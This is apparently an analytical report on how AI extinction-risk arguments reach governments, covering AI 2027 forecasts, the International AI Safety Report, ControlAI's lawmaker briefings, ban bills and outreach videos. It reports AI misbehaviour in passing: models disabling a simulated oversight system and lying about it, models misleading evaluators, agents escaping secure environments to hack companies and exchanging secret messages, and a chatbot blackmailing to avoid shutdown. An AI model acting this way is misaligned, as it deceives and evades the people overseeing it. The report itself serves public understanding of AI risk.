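The authors have publicly revised their forecasts several times. Because the milestones vary, the table shows whether the forecasts moved earlier or later better than it shows by how much. A superhuman coder can do everything a company's best engineer can, but faster and more cheaply. A company with an automated coder would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A company with a superhuman AI researcher would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

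| Date | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder: 2027 among the most likely years; Lifland's median is 2030 |
| July 2025 | The median moves about a year and a half later; 2027 is still a serious possibility |
| April 2026 | Automated coder: Kokotajlo's median moves from late 2029 to mid 2028 |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier; Kokotajlo gives a superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029 |
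| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: all the authors expect one in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down |

In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's first year with actual events in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Most of the scenario's qualitative predictions were on schedule. On the measures they could quantify, progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. They raised this figure to about 75% in July, when more data came in. At 65%, the step from automated coding to superintelligence, which takes up most of 2027 in the scenario, would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029.

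The story's timeline was therefore too fast, but most other forecasts had been too slow. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, the people with the best record on geopolitical questions, had underestimated progress most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies had slightly overestimated it.

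By April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) were moving their forecasts earlier because AI had improved at coding faster than they had expected over the previous three to five months (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put the real world five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given this less than a 4% chance.

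They published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors. They also called for companies to pause or substantially slow the most advanced AI development, ideally across the whole industry and then under an international agreement. The original scenario had avoided such recommendations.

This record is awkward for anyone using *AI 2027* to brief an official, although forecasters who publish their errors are easier to trust than those who don't. An official who heard "2027" in 2025, "later" that summer and "2027 after all" in November 2026 may conclude that nobody knows. That would be close to the truth, since a new piece of evidence moved the forecasters' median by a year or more, but it would be a poor reason to ignore them.

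### A report that governments asked for

The International AI Safety Report exists because governments at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit wanted a shared account of the evidence. The first full edition came out in January 2025. It had 96 contributing experts and ran to nearly 300 pages, according to *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025). The second followed in February 2026, with more than 100 experts and 220 pages.

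*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes its own writing and review process. Twenty-nine countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) are represented on an advisory panel, which gives only technical feedback. The panel includes China but not the United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. The writers have full discretion over the text. Outside specialists read early drafts, then the panel, senior scientists, companies and civil society groups review a combined draft, and the writers incorporate their comments "where appropriate".

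The Report makes no policy recommendations, which probably helps keep so many governments behind it. The 22-word statement on extinction attracted a similarly wide range of people by proposing no remedy. The Report instead describes the problem policymakers face, which it calls the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts before the evidence is conclusive may lock in rules that don't work, but one that waits may leave society exposed to serious harm.

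### How a hundred experts disagree

The contributors do not share a view of extinction risk. The senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for criticising AI hype. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI reviewed the 2026 edition. Lifland, of *AI 2027*, was an informal reviewer. According to a disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent the views of Bengio, any other contributor or any government.

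In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues describe the competing positions, cite research for each and try to find out where people disagree. They do not vote or average their probabilities. Some experts find it plausible that loss of control could lead to outcomes as extreme as human extinction. Others think that AI will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The report traces this dispute to three questions: what future AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave and where people will deploy it.

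This is more useful than a bare statement that experts disagree, because a government can investigate each of the three. But the report gives no probability of its own and doesn't say how many experts hold each view. A minister can quote the first group to justify acting or the second to dismiss the danger.

*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* objects that the measures the 2025 edition discusses for reducing risk are mainly technical, though it praises the Report for pointing out basic problems with current approaches to AI safety. It also argues that a reliable system is not the same as a safe one.

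### What the 2026 edition and the updates changed

The 2025 edition had also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. After consultation, the 2026 edition was narrowed to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI's abilities. Dropping four established problems from the best-known official review of AI risk could support the view that talk of catastrophe crowds out present harms, but the edition still covers scams, sexual deepfakes and job losses. The broader concerns were meant for a new United Nations panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has since produced its *Preliminary Report*.

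The 2026 edition also draws on scenario writing. It includes four scenarios for AI progress to 2030, developed with the OECD and ranging from stagnation to acceleration, and forecasts made with the Forecasting Research Institute. The scenarios and forecasts show possible rates of progress without telling a story about any company or government. Each section now has parts on the difficulties facing policymakers and on gaps in the evidence.

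In October 2025 the team began publishing shorter "Key Updates" between editions because, as Bengio wrote in the foreword, "significant changes can occur on a timescale of months, sometimes weeks". The first, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), reported that the best systems' time horizon on software tasks had risen from 18 minutes to more than two hours in a year. It also described a few laboratory studies in which AI models recognised that they were being tested and misled their evaluators.

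### Ten minutes on loss of control

A busy minister will read a summary. The AI Futures Project's summary of AI 2027 is about a thousand words long and includes eight takeaways. The Report's executive summary is three pages long and has three sentences on loss of control. The table shows what a minister would learn from each.

| Question | *AI 2027* summary | Report's executive summary |
|---|---|---|
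| What happens? | An AI wins the trust of the US government, gets robots built and kills everyone with a bioweapon | AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it |
| Why would an AI do this? | Training gives it long-term goals that nobody intended | No explanation |
| Can it happen now? | No, but perhaps within a few years | No, but current systems are improving in relevant areas |
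| How likely is it? | No figure | No figure |
| What is the warning sign? | Researchers find that the AI has lied about safety research | Models increasingly recognise tests and find loopholes in them |
| What should a government do? | No recommendation, but a clear moment of decision | No recommendation |

After ten minutes with *AI 2027*, the minister could retell the story to a colleague. They would also know that officials in the story could have stopped the system at one point, and why they didn't. They would not know which parts rest on evidence and which the authors invented for the plot, because the summary presents both in the same tone.

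After ten minutes with the Report, the minister could repeat a definition without fear of embarrassment, but might struggle to say how any of it could happen. They might not even realise that extinction is at issue, because the three sentences do not mention it. It comes up in a box on page 76, at the start of the section on loss of control, where Bengio and colleagues write that "some experts give credence" to the marginalisation or extinction of humanity.

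That eight-page section is much better than the summary suggests. For people to lose control, an AI must be able to undermine their oversight, tend to do so, and be deployed where it can do damage. The section lists seven relevant abilities, including deception, persuasion and making copies of itself, and reports evidence on several. In one experiment, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight system, then made false statements about what they had done. However, models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power, which would make it harder for them to copy themselves to new machines.

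*AI 2027* describes the same three conditions in sequence. Agent-4 acquires the abilities, training gives it the tendency, and the committee and then the government give it the access. A minister's adviser could check the story against the Report and see from the story why the conditions matter.

### Who has used them

Vice President JD Vance is the best-known reader of *AI 2027* in government. In May 2025 he told Ross Douthat, a New York Times columnist who had interviewed Kokotajlo, that he had read it and worried about such things. Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause.

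Vance had read AI 2027, but his answer resembles the argument that OpenBrain's leaders make in it for carrying on. A reader of a story about a disastrous race can come to believe that the race is real and still not want to leave it. Two months later the administration published an AI strategy titled "Winning the Race", so there is little reason to think that the scenario had changed its policy.

CFG, a European think tank, informally consulted the *AI 2027* team while preparing its own scenarios on advanced AI. The AI Futures Project also offers to run its tabletop exercise for other groups, which may suit officials who won't read the full text.

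Governments' support for the International AI Safety Report is much more visible. Two ministers wrote forewords to the 2026 edition. According to the press release, PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the findings would inform discussions at that month's AI Impact Summit in India. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI, said the Report would be showcased there. This is good evidence that the Report has official standing, but it does not show that anybody at the summit had read it or agreed to anything because of it.

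The forewords give some idea of what ministers wanted to take from the report. Narayan wrote about trust, adoption and "prosperity for all". Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for information technology, called safety and security critical priorities and mentioned thresholds for dangerous abilities, but put more weight on fair access to computing power and data. Neither mentioned loss of control or extinction. Forewords are diplomatic documents, and officials may well have drafted both, but these two suggest that a government can sponsor a review of these dangers without having to talk about them.

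Journalists were blunter than the Report. *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on the German technology news site heise online, said that risks are growing because existing safety practices cannot keep up, while the Report's executive summary says that safeguards are improving but still have significant limitations. Bengio also spoke more freely in an interview than in the Report. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, he said that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", that people could not be "in total denial" about the risks, and that the next move was up to policymakers.

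### The price of detail

Each detail in a story makes it easier to picture but less likely to be exactly right. If a plot has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening given the steps before it, the chance of the whole sequence is only about 11%. A critic can therefore be right that *AI 2027* will not happen as written, but this is little evidence against the danger, because many other routes lead to the same ending. *AI 2027* acknowledges that it depicts one of many possible futures. But a politician who sees one prediction fail, such as a theft forecast for February 2027 that never happens, may not distinguish an error in the scenario from evidence against the danger.

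A review of evidence makes fewer specific claims of this sort that could be proved wrong, but it goes out of date just as fast. Bengio and colleagues considered research from before December 2025, and wrote that AI had shown rudimentary forms of the dangerous abilities in laboratory settings but not consistently in deployment. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into other companies. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #79*, report that OpenAI's agents had been communicating and collaborating beforehand. People did not permanently lose control of these systems, so the incidents do not contradict the Report's main judgement, but they make its description of the evidence look out of date after five months.

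Politicians also responded faster to the incidents than they are known to have responded to either document. Members of Congress demanded urgent action to find out what had happened and prevent a repeat. The documents may have helped them understand the news, but nobody has shown this.

Detail also helps campaigners test their own proposals. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* argued that many ideas for managing advanced AI fail once you try to write a plausible story in which they help. A demand for international oversight, for example, sounds reasonable until the writer has to decide who inspects the data centres and what happens when a country refuses. The team then applied the test to its own ideas in its next scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which describes how it thinks governments should act. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) covered the scenario in *AISN #77*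 in July 2026.

In their summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox explain that under this plan countries would pause in the mid-2030s at AI that outperforms top human experts. The authors give the plan, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Even if it does happen, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15%. He compares this to playing Russian roulette with everyone, but thinks every alternative is worse.

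## Private briefings: ControlAI and lawmakers

Few legislators will read a 220-page review of the evidence or a month-by-month scenario, so ControlAI asks them for a 45-minute meeting, where it explains extinction risk in person and then asks for a public signature. By August 2026 it had briefed more than 400 lawmakers in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States, according to ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI*. In September one of its British supporters introduced a bill that ControlAI had drafted to ban superintelligence.

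### What lawmakers know beforehand

The most detailed account of these meetings is *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by García Martínez, a policy adviser at ControlAI. She briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. Just over a third were MPs, about as many were members of the House of Lords, and the rest sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

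She estimates that 80–85% of them were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using a chatbot for simple tasks such as helping with a speech. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems, and some peers have none. Hardly anybody in these offices had time to research the subject.

American local officials seem to have started from a similar position. Sophia Hatz, Noemi Dreksler and colleagues surveyed them in 2022 and again in 2023, after ChatGPT had made AI a common topic. Many felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. They expected harms such as surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation, and most supported government oversight. Support was stronger among Democrats, but by the second survey most Republicans also favoured oversight. If national legislators think similarly, they already accept that AI needs rules, and campaigners'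 harder task is to explain extinction risk, which few of them have in mind.

García Martínez wrote in the comments on LessWrong, where she posts as leticiagarcia, that politicians' personal backgrounds, such as earlier work on regulation, usually affected their reactions more than their party did. She had expected Labour and Conservative politicians to react differently.

### The 45 minutes

García Martínez first approached parliamentarians with a known interest in AI. This was slow, so she also began writing to others, and more of them accepted than she had expected. She followed up relentlessly, because busy politicians tend to answer whatever is at the top of their inbox. At the end of each meeting, she tried to ask for an introduction to a colleague.

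She opens by quoting the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement and handing over the list of signatories. If she began by asserting that AI could kill everyone, a lawmaker would reply "How so?", and she thinks an adviser from a campaign group lacks the authority to answer convincingly. She explains who Hinton and Bengio are, points out the heads of the AI companies and lets the lawmaker read. Some lawmakers remark that even Bill Gates signed. If they look surprised, she tells them that she was too and that she asked herself what was driving the concern, which leads into her explanation.

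The list gets her a hearing, but it doesn't show that the signers support ControlAI's remedy. A headline on ControlAI's website, "Top experts say AI poses an extinction risk on par with nuclear war", also overstates the statement, much as the Center for AI Safety's press release did.

Next she explains that AI is "grown, not built". Some lawmakers assume that an engineer must have programmed everything an AI does, and they cannot make sense of loss of control until they drop this idea. She quotes Dario Amodei's guess that researchers understand perhaps 3% of how AI systems work. Then she explains that companies are building both tools and agents that act with little human instruction.

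She cites experiments by Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, in which models schemed in pursuit of their goals. A video shows the main results in under two minutes. She also brings recent newspaper articles, which lawmakers often ask to keep, and a YouGov poll for ControlAI in which 87% of respondents wanted developers to prove that their systems are safe before release. To argue for regulation, she points out that engineers have to show that a bridge will hold before anyone drives over it. She keeps such examples short because they can distract the meeting from AI.

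García Martínez leaves out most of the technical detail because lawmakers who back the campaign will have to defend it in their own words, including to constituents. Civil servants gave one LessWrong reader similar advice, telling him to explain things as if to a 12-year-old and to make two points at most.

Lawmakers raise some of the same doubts repeatedly. The table gives García Martínez's answers.

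| Doubt | Answer |
|---|---|
| Company heads exaggerate the danger to attract investment | Scientists such as Hinton and Bengio warn of it too, and some company employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to speak out |
| ChatGPT is "only good for chicken recipes" | Real examples of worrying AI behaviour |
| We couldn't even get videos of suicides off the internet | Nobody can uninvent a technology after its release, so the time to act is now |
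| A company's board would stop a dangerous project | Do boards always prevent harm? |
| An AI would have to be conscious or evil to scheme | It only has to work out that its developer's intended strategy is not the best one for its own goals |
| China will build it anyway | A race to build something nobody understands is neither desirable nor inevitable |

The answer about boards works because it only needs to show that a safeguard can fail, and it does. The answer about China is weaker because it explains why a race would be bad but not what Britain should do if China carries on, which was the question that stopped Vance.

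At the end of the meeting, she asks the lawmaker to sign a public statement. She judges the meeting mainly by whether the lawmaker signs, introduces her to colleagues or offers to sponsor an event in Parliament. She doesn't treat compliments as evidence of success, because politicians are too polite to tell a visitor that the meeting wasted their time.

### From one in three to one in two

One in three of the lawmakers García Martínez met backed the campaign publicly, even though people had told ControlAI at the start that no lawmaker would support such strong wording. The organisation's later figures are higher.

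| Date | Lawmakers briefed | Supporters | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Over 70 in the UK | – | About 1 in 3 |
| March 2026 | 279 in all countries | Over 110 in the UK | About 1 in 2 of those briefed in the UK |
| May 2026 | Over 160 meetings in the UK | 125 in the UK | 48.5% |
| August 2026 | Over 400 in four countries | Over 125 in the UK, over 30 in Canada | – |

The May 2026 figures come from an assessment that lgonza and a co-author published on the Effective Altruism Forum. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped found. They acknowledge the conflict of interest and say that ControlAI commented on their draft. They also recommend that donors give ControlAI more money.

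The 48.5% covers only politicians who were not already supporters when the meeting began. If each of the 160 meetings was with a different such politician, the briefings produced about 78 signatures. The other 47 or so supporters, more than a third of the total, would have signed by email or before the briefing started, so a request alone may have been enough for them.

The share who signed also excludes lawmakers who ignored ControlAI's emails or declined to meet. Those who agree to a 45-minute briefing on the dangers of AI are probably more open to the message than those who don't. Of the 125 supporters, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, so only about 7% of MPs had signed.

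ControlAI had no comparison group either. It could have randomized the order in which it briefed the lawmakers who agreed to meet, asked all of them for a signature at the same time, and compared those already briefed with those still waiting. Without a test like this, nobody can say how many would have signed after reading a letter or hearing a milder pitch that didn't mention extinction. The rise from one in three to one in two could have come from a better pitch, more news coverage of AI, or a change in how ControlAI counted.

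lgonza and the co-author tried to fill this gap by comparing ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. ControlAI recruited about 94 parliamentarians a year, while the People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on the European Union, recruited 87 and Zero Hour, a climate campaign, about 45. They also write that ControlAI got more signatures per employee than Zero Hour. Their own figures don't clearly show this. They credit Zero Hour with one or two staff working on Parliament, which gives 22 to 45 signatures per person each year, and ControlAI's figure is 31.

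The comparison shows that ControlAI recruited quickly for a group that started with no contacts in Parliament and an unfamiliar subject. But two of the other campaigns contributed to much larger results. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask led to the Climate Change Act, and the People's Pledge contributed to the Brexit referendum.

### What signing costs

The statement that British lawmakers sign has three parts. The first reports that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called for reducing extinction risk to be a global priority. A politician can sign this part without agreeing with them. The second commits signers to the view that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security". The third calls on the government to deliver "on its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

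This wording is fairly easy to sign because it lets a Labour MP ask the government to keep its word and a Conservative point out that it hasn't, without either having to support a ban. lgonza and the co-author still consider the request demanding, because the subject is technical and the politician's name goes on a public list next to the word "extinction".

CRISPY, a LessWrong reader, concluded from García Martínez's success that if a small group could move officials this easily by frightening them, lobbyists with something to offer could move them further. Lobbyists do have more access. Between late 2024 and late 2025, lgonza and the co-author counted at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the industry or its allies, and about one between ministers and ControlAI. ControlAI mostly briefs backbenchers and peers, who can sign statements and propose bills but do not run the government.

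A tougher test came in September 2026, when ControlAI published a letter asking the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a ban. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers signed it, including 15 former ministers. If they were all among the 93 supporters at Westminster, about three-quarters of that group went from asking for regulation to asking for a ban. Some may have been new, and AI was much more prominent in the news by then, but the letter still suggests that many of the earlier supporters hadn't signed just out of courtesy.

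### Canada and the United States

In Canada, one ControlAI employee met about 100 lawmakers in nine months. By August 2026, more than 30 Canadian lawmakers supported the campaign, close to the one in three that García Martínez reported. ControlAI also says its work led to a series of parliamentary hearings on AI risk and superintelligence. ControlAI staff testified, as did Malo Bourgon of MIRI, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and David Krueger.

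For campaigners, a hearing has one advantage over a signature, because it puts the argument on the public record and lets legislators question it. But ControlAI is again crediting itself, and the committee might well have taken up such a prominent subject anyway.

The American operation has a wider reach but has gathered fewer signatures. In about nine months, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time employees briefed 18 members of Congress and staff in more than 90 congressional offices. ControlAI has also helped people send more than 195,000 messages to their elected officials in support of a ban. It refuses to back policies that don't address extinction risk, such as a moratorium on data centres, which makes it harder to ally with people who oppose AI for other reasons.

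Other people also brief Congress, and some disagree with ControlAI. In April 2026, members attended a quiet roundtable where fears of destruction came up. Robert Atkinson, the founder of a technology think tank, told them, "I don't think it's going to kill us." According to an account published by the Office of Rep. Min, he also urged the government to fund safety research seriously. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, was more worried that the country would lose its competitive edge if it failed to act. Lawmakers at the roundtable heard experts rank several dangers differently, whereas a ControlAI briefing usually has nobody to argue the other side.

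### Lawmakers who want something specific

Representative Ted Lieu signed the 2023 statement, and lgonza and their co-author found no other sitting legislator who had. Yet Lieu complained that when people told him they feared frontier models without naming a specific threat, they gave him too little to legislate on. If even he found such warnings too vague, they are unlikely to be enough for a colleague who has never thought about the subject.

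Orpheus16, who had briefed congressional staff in 2023, made a similar point in a comment on García Martínez's account, saying that he was meeting more and more policymakers who partly understood the problem but were confused about what to do. She replied that ControlAI wanted an independent regulator and three kinds of licence: one for training models with more than 10^25 calculations, one for cloud providers above a certain computing capacity, and one for developers whose applications make a licensed model more capable. The regulator could also forbid certain work, including work on superintelligence and AI that improves itself.

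None of these details appear in the statement that lawmakers sign, but ControlAI has them ready for anyone who asks.

The Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that lobbied Congress directly, started with detailed policy. In 2024 it published a model bill that would have required developers to get permits for the most powerful systems. It ran out of funding in 2025. That year its director, Jason Green-Lowe, argued that people worried about AI were spending too much on research and too little on advocacy. The group's closure is better evidence about donors than about Congress, because a group can lose its funding whether or not lawmakers find it useful. It also left unknown whether several more years of meetings would have produced a law.

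Lieu's objection has since lost some of its force. In 2026 his office published an article that called mandatory standards for frontier models necessary and named specific threats: insecure government databases, vulnerable bank accounts and stolen identities. Legislators can write laws about these threats, but they are far less severe than extinction, so a campaigner who supplies the specifics that lawmakers want may end up with a law that addresses only hacking.

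### Two bills to ban superintelligence

In September 2026, legislators in Britain and the United States proposed bans within weeks of each other.

| | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Bill | Artificial Superintelligence Bill | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538 / S. 5493) |
| Sponsors | Alex Sobel, a Labour MP | Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat |
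| Timing | Introduced on 8 September | Announced on 3 September, unveiled on 23 September |
| Meaning of superintelligence | AI that can seriously damage national security because it can override or evade human authorities | AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity |
| Other measures | Restrictions on precursors; a duty to seek a global ban | A pause on advanced AI until a new federal department has set safety rules; a search for international agreements |
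| Penalties | Large fines or prison | Up to 20 years in prison, and a "corporate death penalty" |

Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short case for a new law. The government opposes his bill. The Commons scheduled a second reading for 13 November, but such bills often get no debate on the appointed day because others are ahead of them. Private members' bills very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Support for restrictions extends beyond Labour. Mansfield (2026), in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*, reported that Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party, planned to call for binding rules and an international agreement in a Commons debate on 26 October.

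The American bill goes further, because it would pause work on advanced AI short of superintelligence. Companies would have to submit their plans to the new department before development and get its approval before public release. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it. The environmental group Food & Water Watch also endorsed it, and its petition, *Congress*, cites AI scientists' warnings that AI has a greater than 10% chance of wiping out humanity.

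Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that also worries about superintelligence, praised the bill's sponsors but was unwilling to join them, and wanted "a more measured approach". That week President Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Pinsent Masons thought the bill was unlikely to get far because the administration and the Republican majority in Congress opposed it. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

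Both bills show how hard it is to turn the extinction argument into law. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders and Casar, covers AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which is closer to what most people call artificial general intelligence than to superintelligence. On the day they announced the bill, OpenAI released its Astra model, which the company's president said might qualify as artificial general intelligence (Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026)). So on one reading, a ban meant for future technology would cover a product already on sale. The bill would also ban AI with "precursor characteristics" such as the ability to deceive humans, which some models have already shown in laboratory tests.

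The British definition is based on what a system could do to national security rather than on a comparison with humans. This is closer to the danger that ControlAI describes in its briefings, but a regulator would have to judge whether an AI could escape control before it did.

### Briefings or events?

ControlAI's influence on the British bill is easy to trace. When Lord Hunt of Kings Heath opened a Lords debate on a moratorium in January 2026, he thanked ControlAI for "the support it is giving me", according to Parallel Parliament (2026). In March Sobel, who had signed the campaign statement, proposed amending a cybersecurity bill to let a minister order data centres to shut down in an emergency. He worked on the amendment with ControlAI, according to its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, and 11 MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. ControlAI then wrote the ban with the help of Daniel Greenberg,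 a parliamentary lawyer, and had published it as the *UK ASI Draft Bill* by late May.

The draft bill therefore came before the incidents of July 2026, when AI agents broke into other companies' systems, so those incidents could not have prompted it. They may partly explain its reception, since the letter to Burnham came out two months later, during a wider argument about slowing AI down. ControlAI had also recruited well-connected allies by then. Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, described Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the Lords, as leading the effort through the group.

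Events explain more of the American bill than briefings do. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, gives the reasons for the bill at length, including the July break-ins, the secret messages that more than 1,000 OpenAI agents sent one another, the nearly two weeks it took OpenAI to notice, and earlier promises by AI companies to stop if their systems became unsafe. It does not mention ControlAI or any briefing.

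Other members of Congress were reacting to the same events. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, sent OpenAI 16 questions about the attack on Hugging Face, and IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, identified autonomous cyberattacks as a reason for Congress's new attention to AI. Karadeglija (2026) reported in *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around the world* that the heads of some of the biggest AI companies were calling for action in the same month. Any of this could have influenced a senator who had never met a campaigner.

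Briefings may still have mattered in Washington. Lawmakers had been discussing the danger since at least April, and by September ControlAI had spent more than a year explaining loss of control to congressional offices. Staff who had heard that explanation would have found it easier to see why the break-ins were more than an ordinary security failure. But nobody has compared the offices ControlAI briefed with those it did not, so its contribution to the American bill is unknown.

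## Videos, influencers and political allies as messengers

Bernie Sanders had heard about superintelligence from a campaigner well before the July break-ins. By April 2026 he had appeared in a viral video on the subject with Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic security engineer. Ladish founded Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies how AI can evade human control. He came to think there was plenty of research on this but too few people who could explain it to the public.

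Ladish is part of a wider effort that relies on the messenger as much as the message. Someone who would never open a long report on AI may listen for 20 minutes to a person they already watch every week. The best account of this effort is *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, a Washington Post report from April 2026 that The Philadelphia Inquirer republished. According to the report, wealthy donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the previous decade on getting elite institutions to take the risk seriously.

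ControlAI's viewing figures help explain the change. The videos on its own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. It paid another YouTuber to collaborate on a video that drew 1.6 million views, and sponsored an episode of Hank Green's science channel SciShow that drew 1.8 million.

### Creators with their own audiences

The Frame Fellowship supported about a dozen experienced video makers for eight weeks. They included former climate activists and somebody who had made videos about books. Each had to devote 60% of their output during the fellowship to AI's effects on society. Eligible topics ranged from workplace automation to catastrophe, so a fellow could meet the requirement without mentioning extinction.

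One fellow, Janet Oganah, can probably reach people whom MIRI never will. About 70% of her audience are women, and many are in Britain, East Africa or the African diaspora. However, she posts mainly about AI and jobs.

The Future of Life Institute also pays for such content. It has funded 30 projects since 2025, and its application form mentions a budget of $100,000 a month.

A creator who accepts sponsorship may still disagree with the sponsor. Green told the Post that he took a range of views on AI seriously but leaned towards "it's silly to think AI would kill us". On his personal channel, he has done unsponsored interviews with a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and with critics of AI hype. His independence is presumably a large part of why viewers trust him, but it also means ControlAI cannot count on him to endorse its main claim.

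Creators also depend on clicks. Drew Spartz, who runs the YouTube channel Species, made a video about the Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper. It went on to reach 10 million views. The detail was real, but a creator who learns from this will look for the most frightening detail in the next paper too. MIRI aims to sound exactly as alarmed as the situation warrants, but that is hard to do when more alarming titles attract more views.

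Chris Lehane of OpenAI blamed "doomers" and their rhetoric after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home. An online account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. This doesn't show the book caused the attack, but opponents can easily cite it against anyone who tells millions of people that a few companies may kill them.

The trailer for *The AI Doc*, a documentary about the possible threat from superhuman AI, prominently features Ladish and had 5.8 million YouTube views by April. That is more than three times the audience of the SciShow episode, but people who watch the trailer hear the film's argument only if they go on to watch the film.

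### What a minute of attention costs

*Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* (Abramovitch and Chen, 2025) gives the most detailed public estimate of what these videos cost. GiveWell compares charities by how much good they do per dollar, and Abramovitch and Chen wanted to do something similar for AI safety, starting with YouTube. They multiplied a channel's views by the length of its videos and the share of each video that people watch, then divided by the cost.

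Robert Miles has explained AI safety on YouTube for about ten years. By one estimate, his videos had cost about $100,000 a year, or $1 million in total, and people had watched 31.6 million minutes of them. That is 31.6 minutes per dollar, or about three cents a minute. The table compares this with other ways of buying attention.

| Method | Calculation | Minutes per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Miles's channel | 31.6 million minutes ÷ $1 million | 31.6 |
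| Paying people the average global wage to watch | 60 minutes ÷ $6 | 10 |
| Paying YouTube to promote an existing video | 15 seconds for $0.03 | 8.3 |
| A 30-second Super Bowl advertisement | 120 million people × 0.5 minutes ÷ $8 million | 7.5 |

Only the figure for Miles includes the cost of making the video, so his real advantage is larger than the table suggests.

Abramovitch and Chen then adjusted the minutes for quality, using three more factors:

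- **Audience:** how much a typical viewer matters compared with a random person. They suggested that the President of the United States might count as a billion people.
- **Fidelity:** how important the message is and how well the video gets it across. Miles's average video counts as 1.
- **Alignment:** how closely the message matches what the donor wants to say, from −1 (the exact opposite) to 1.

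The estimate gave Miles's audience a rating of 12, according to a creator who commented on it. If a donor fully agrees with Miles, the result is 31.6 × 12 × 1 × 1, or about 380 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. Most of that number comes from the judgement that one of his viewers is worth twelve other people. Abramovitch defended the rating by saying that everybody he asked had named Miles first, and that three people said they worked in AI safety because of Miles's videos.

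They concluded that good channels produce roughly 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar, "or about 2.5-5 hours". Those hours exceed the time people actually spent watching, because the quality adjustment multiplied the minutes viewed.

The raw data were uncertain too. The same creator recalculated his own score as 389, compared with Abramovitch and Chen's 18. He said they had counted only a tenth of his viewing time and had put his costs at $24,000, three times what he had been paid. Abramovitch welcomed corrections to the data but insisted on counting unpaid work as a cost, arguing that nobody works unpaid for ever. The creator also doubted that people watch a third of a typical podcast, because viewers watched an average of 12% of his own most popular ones.

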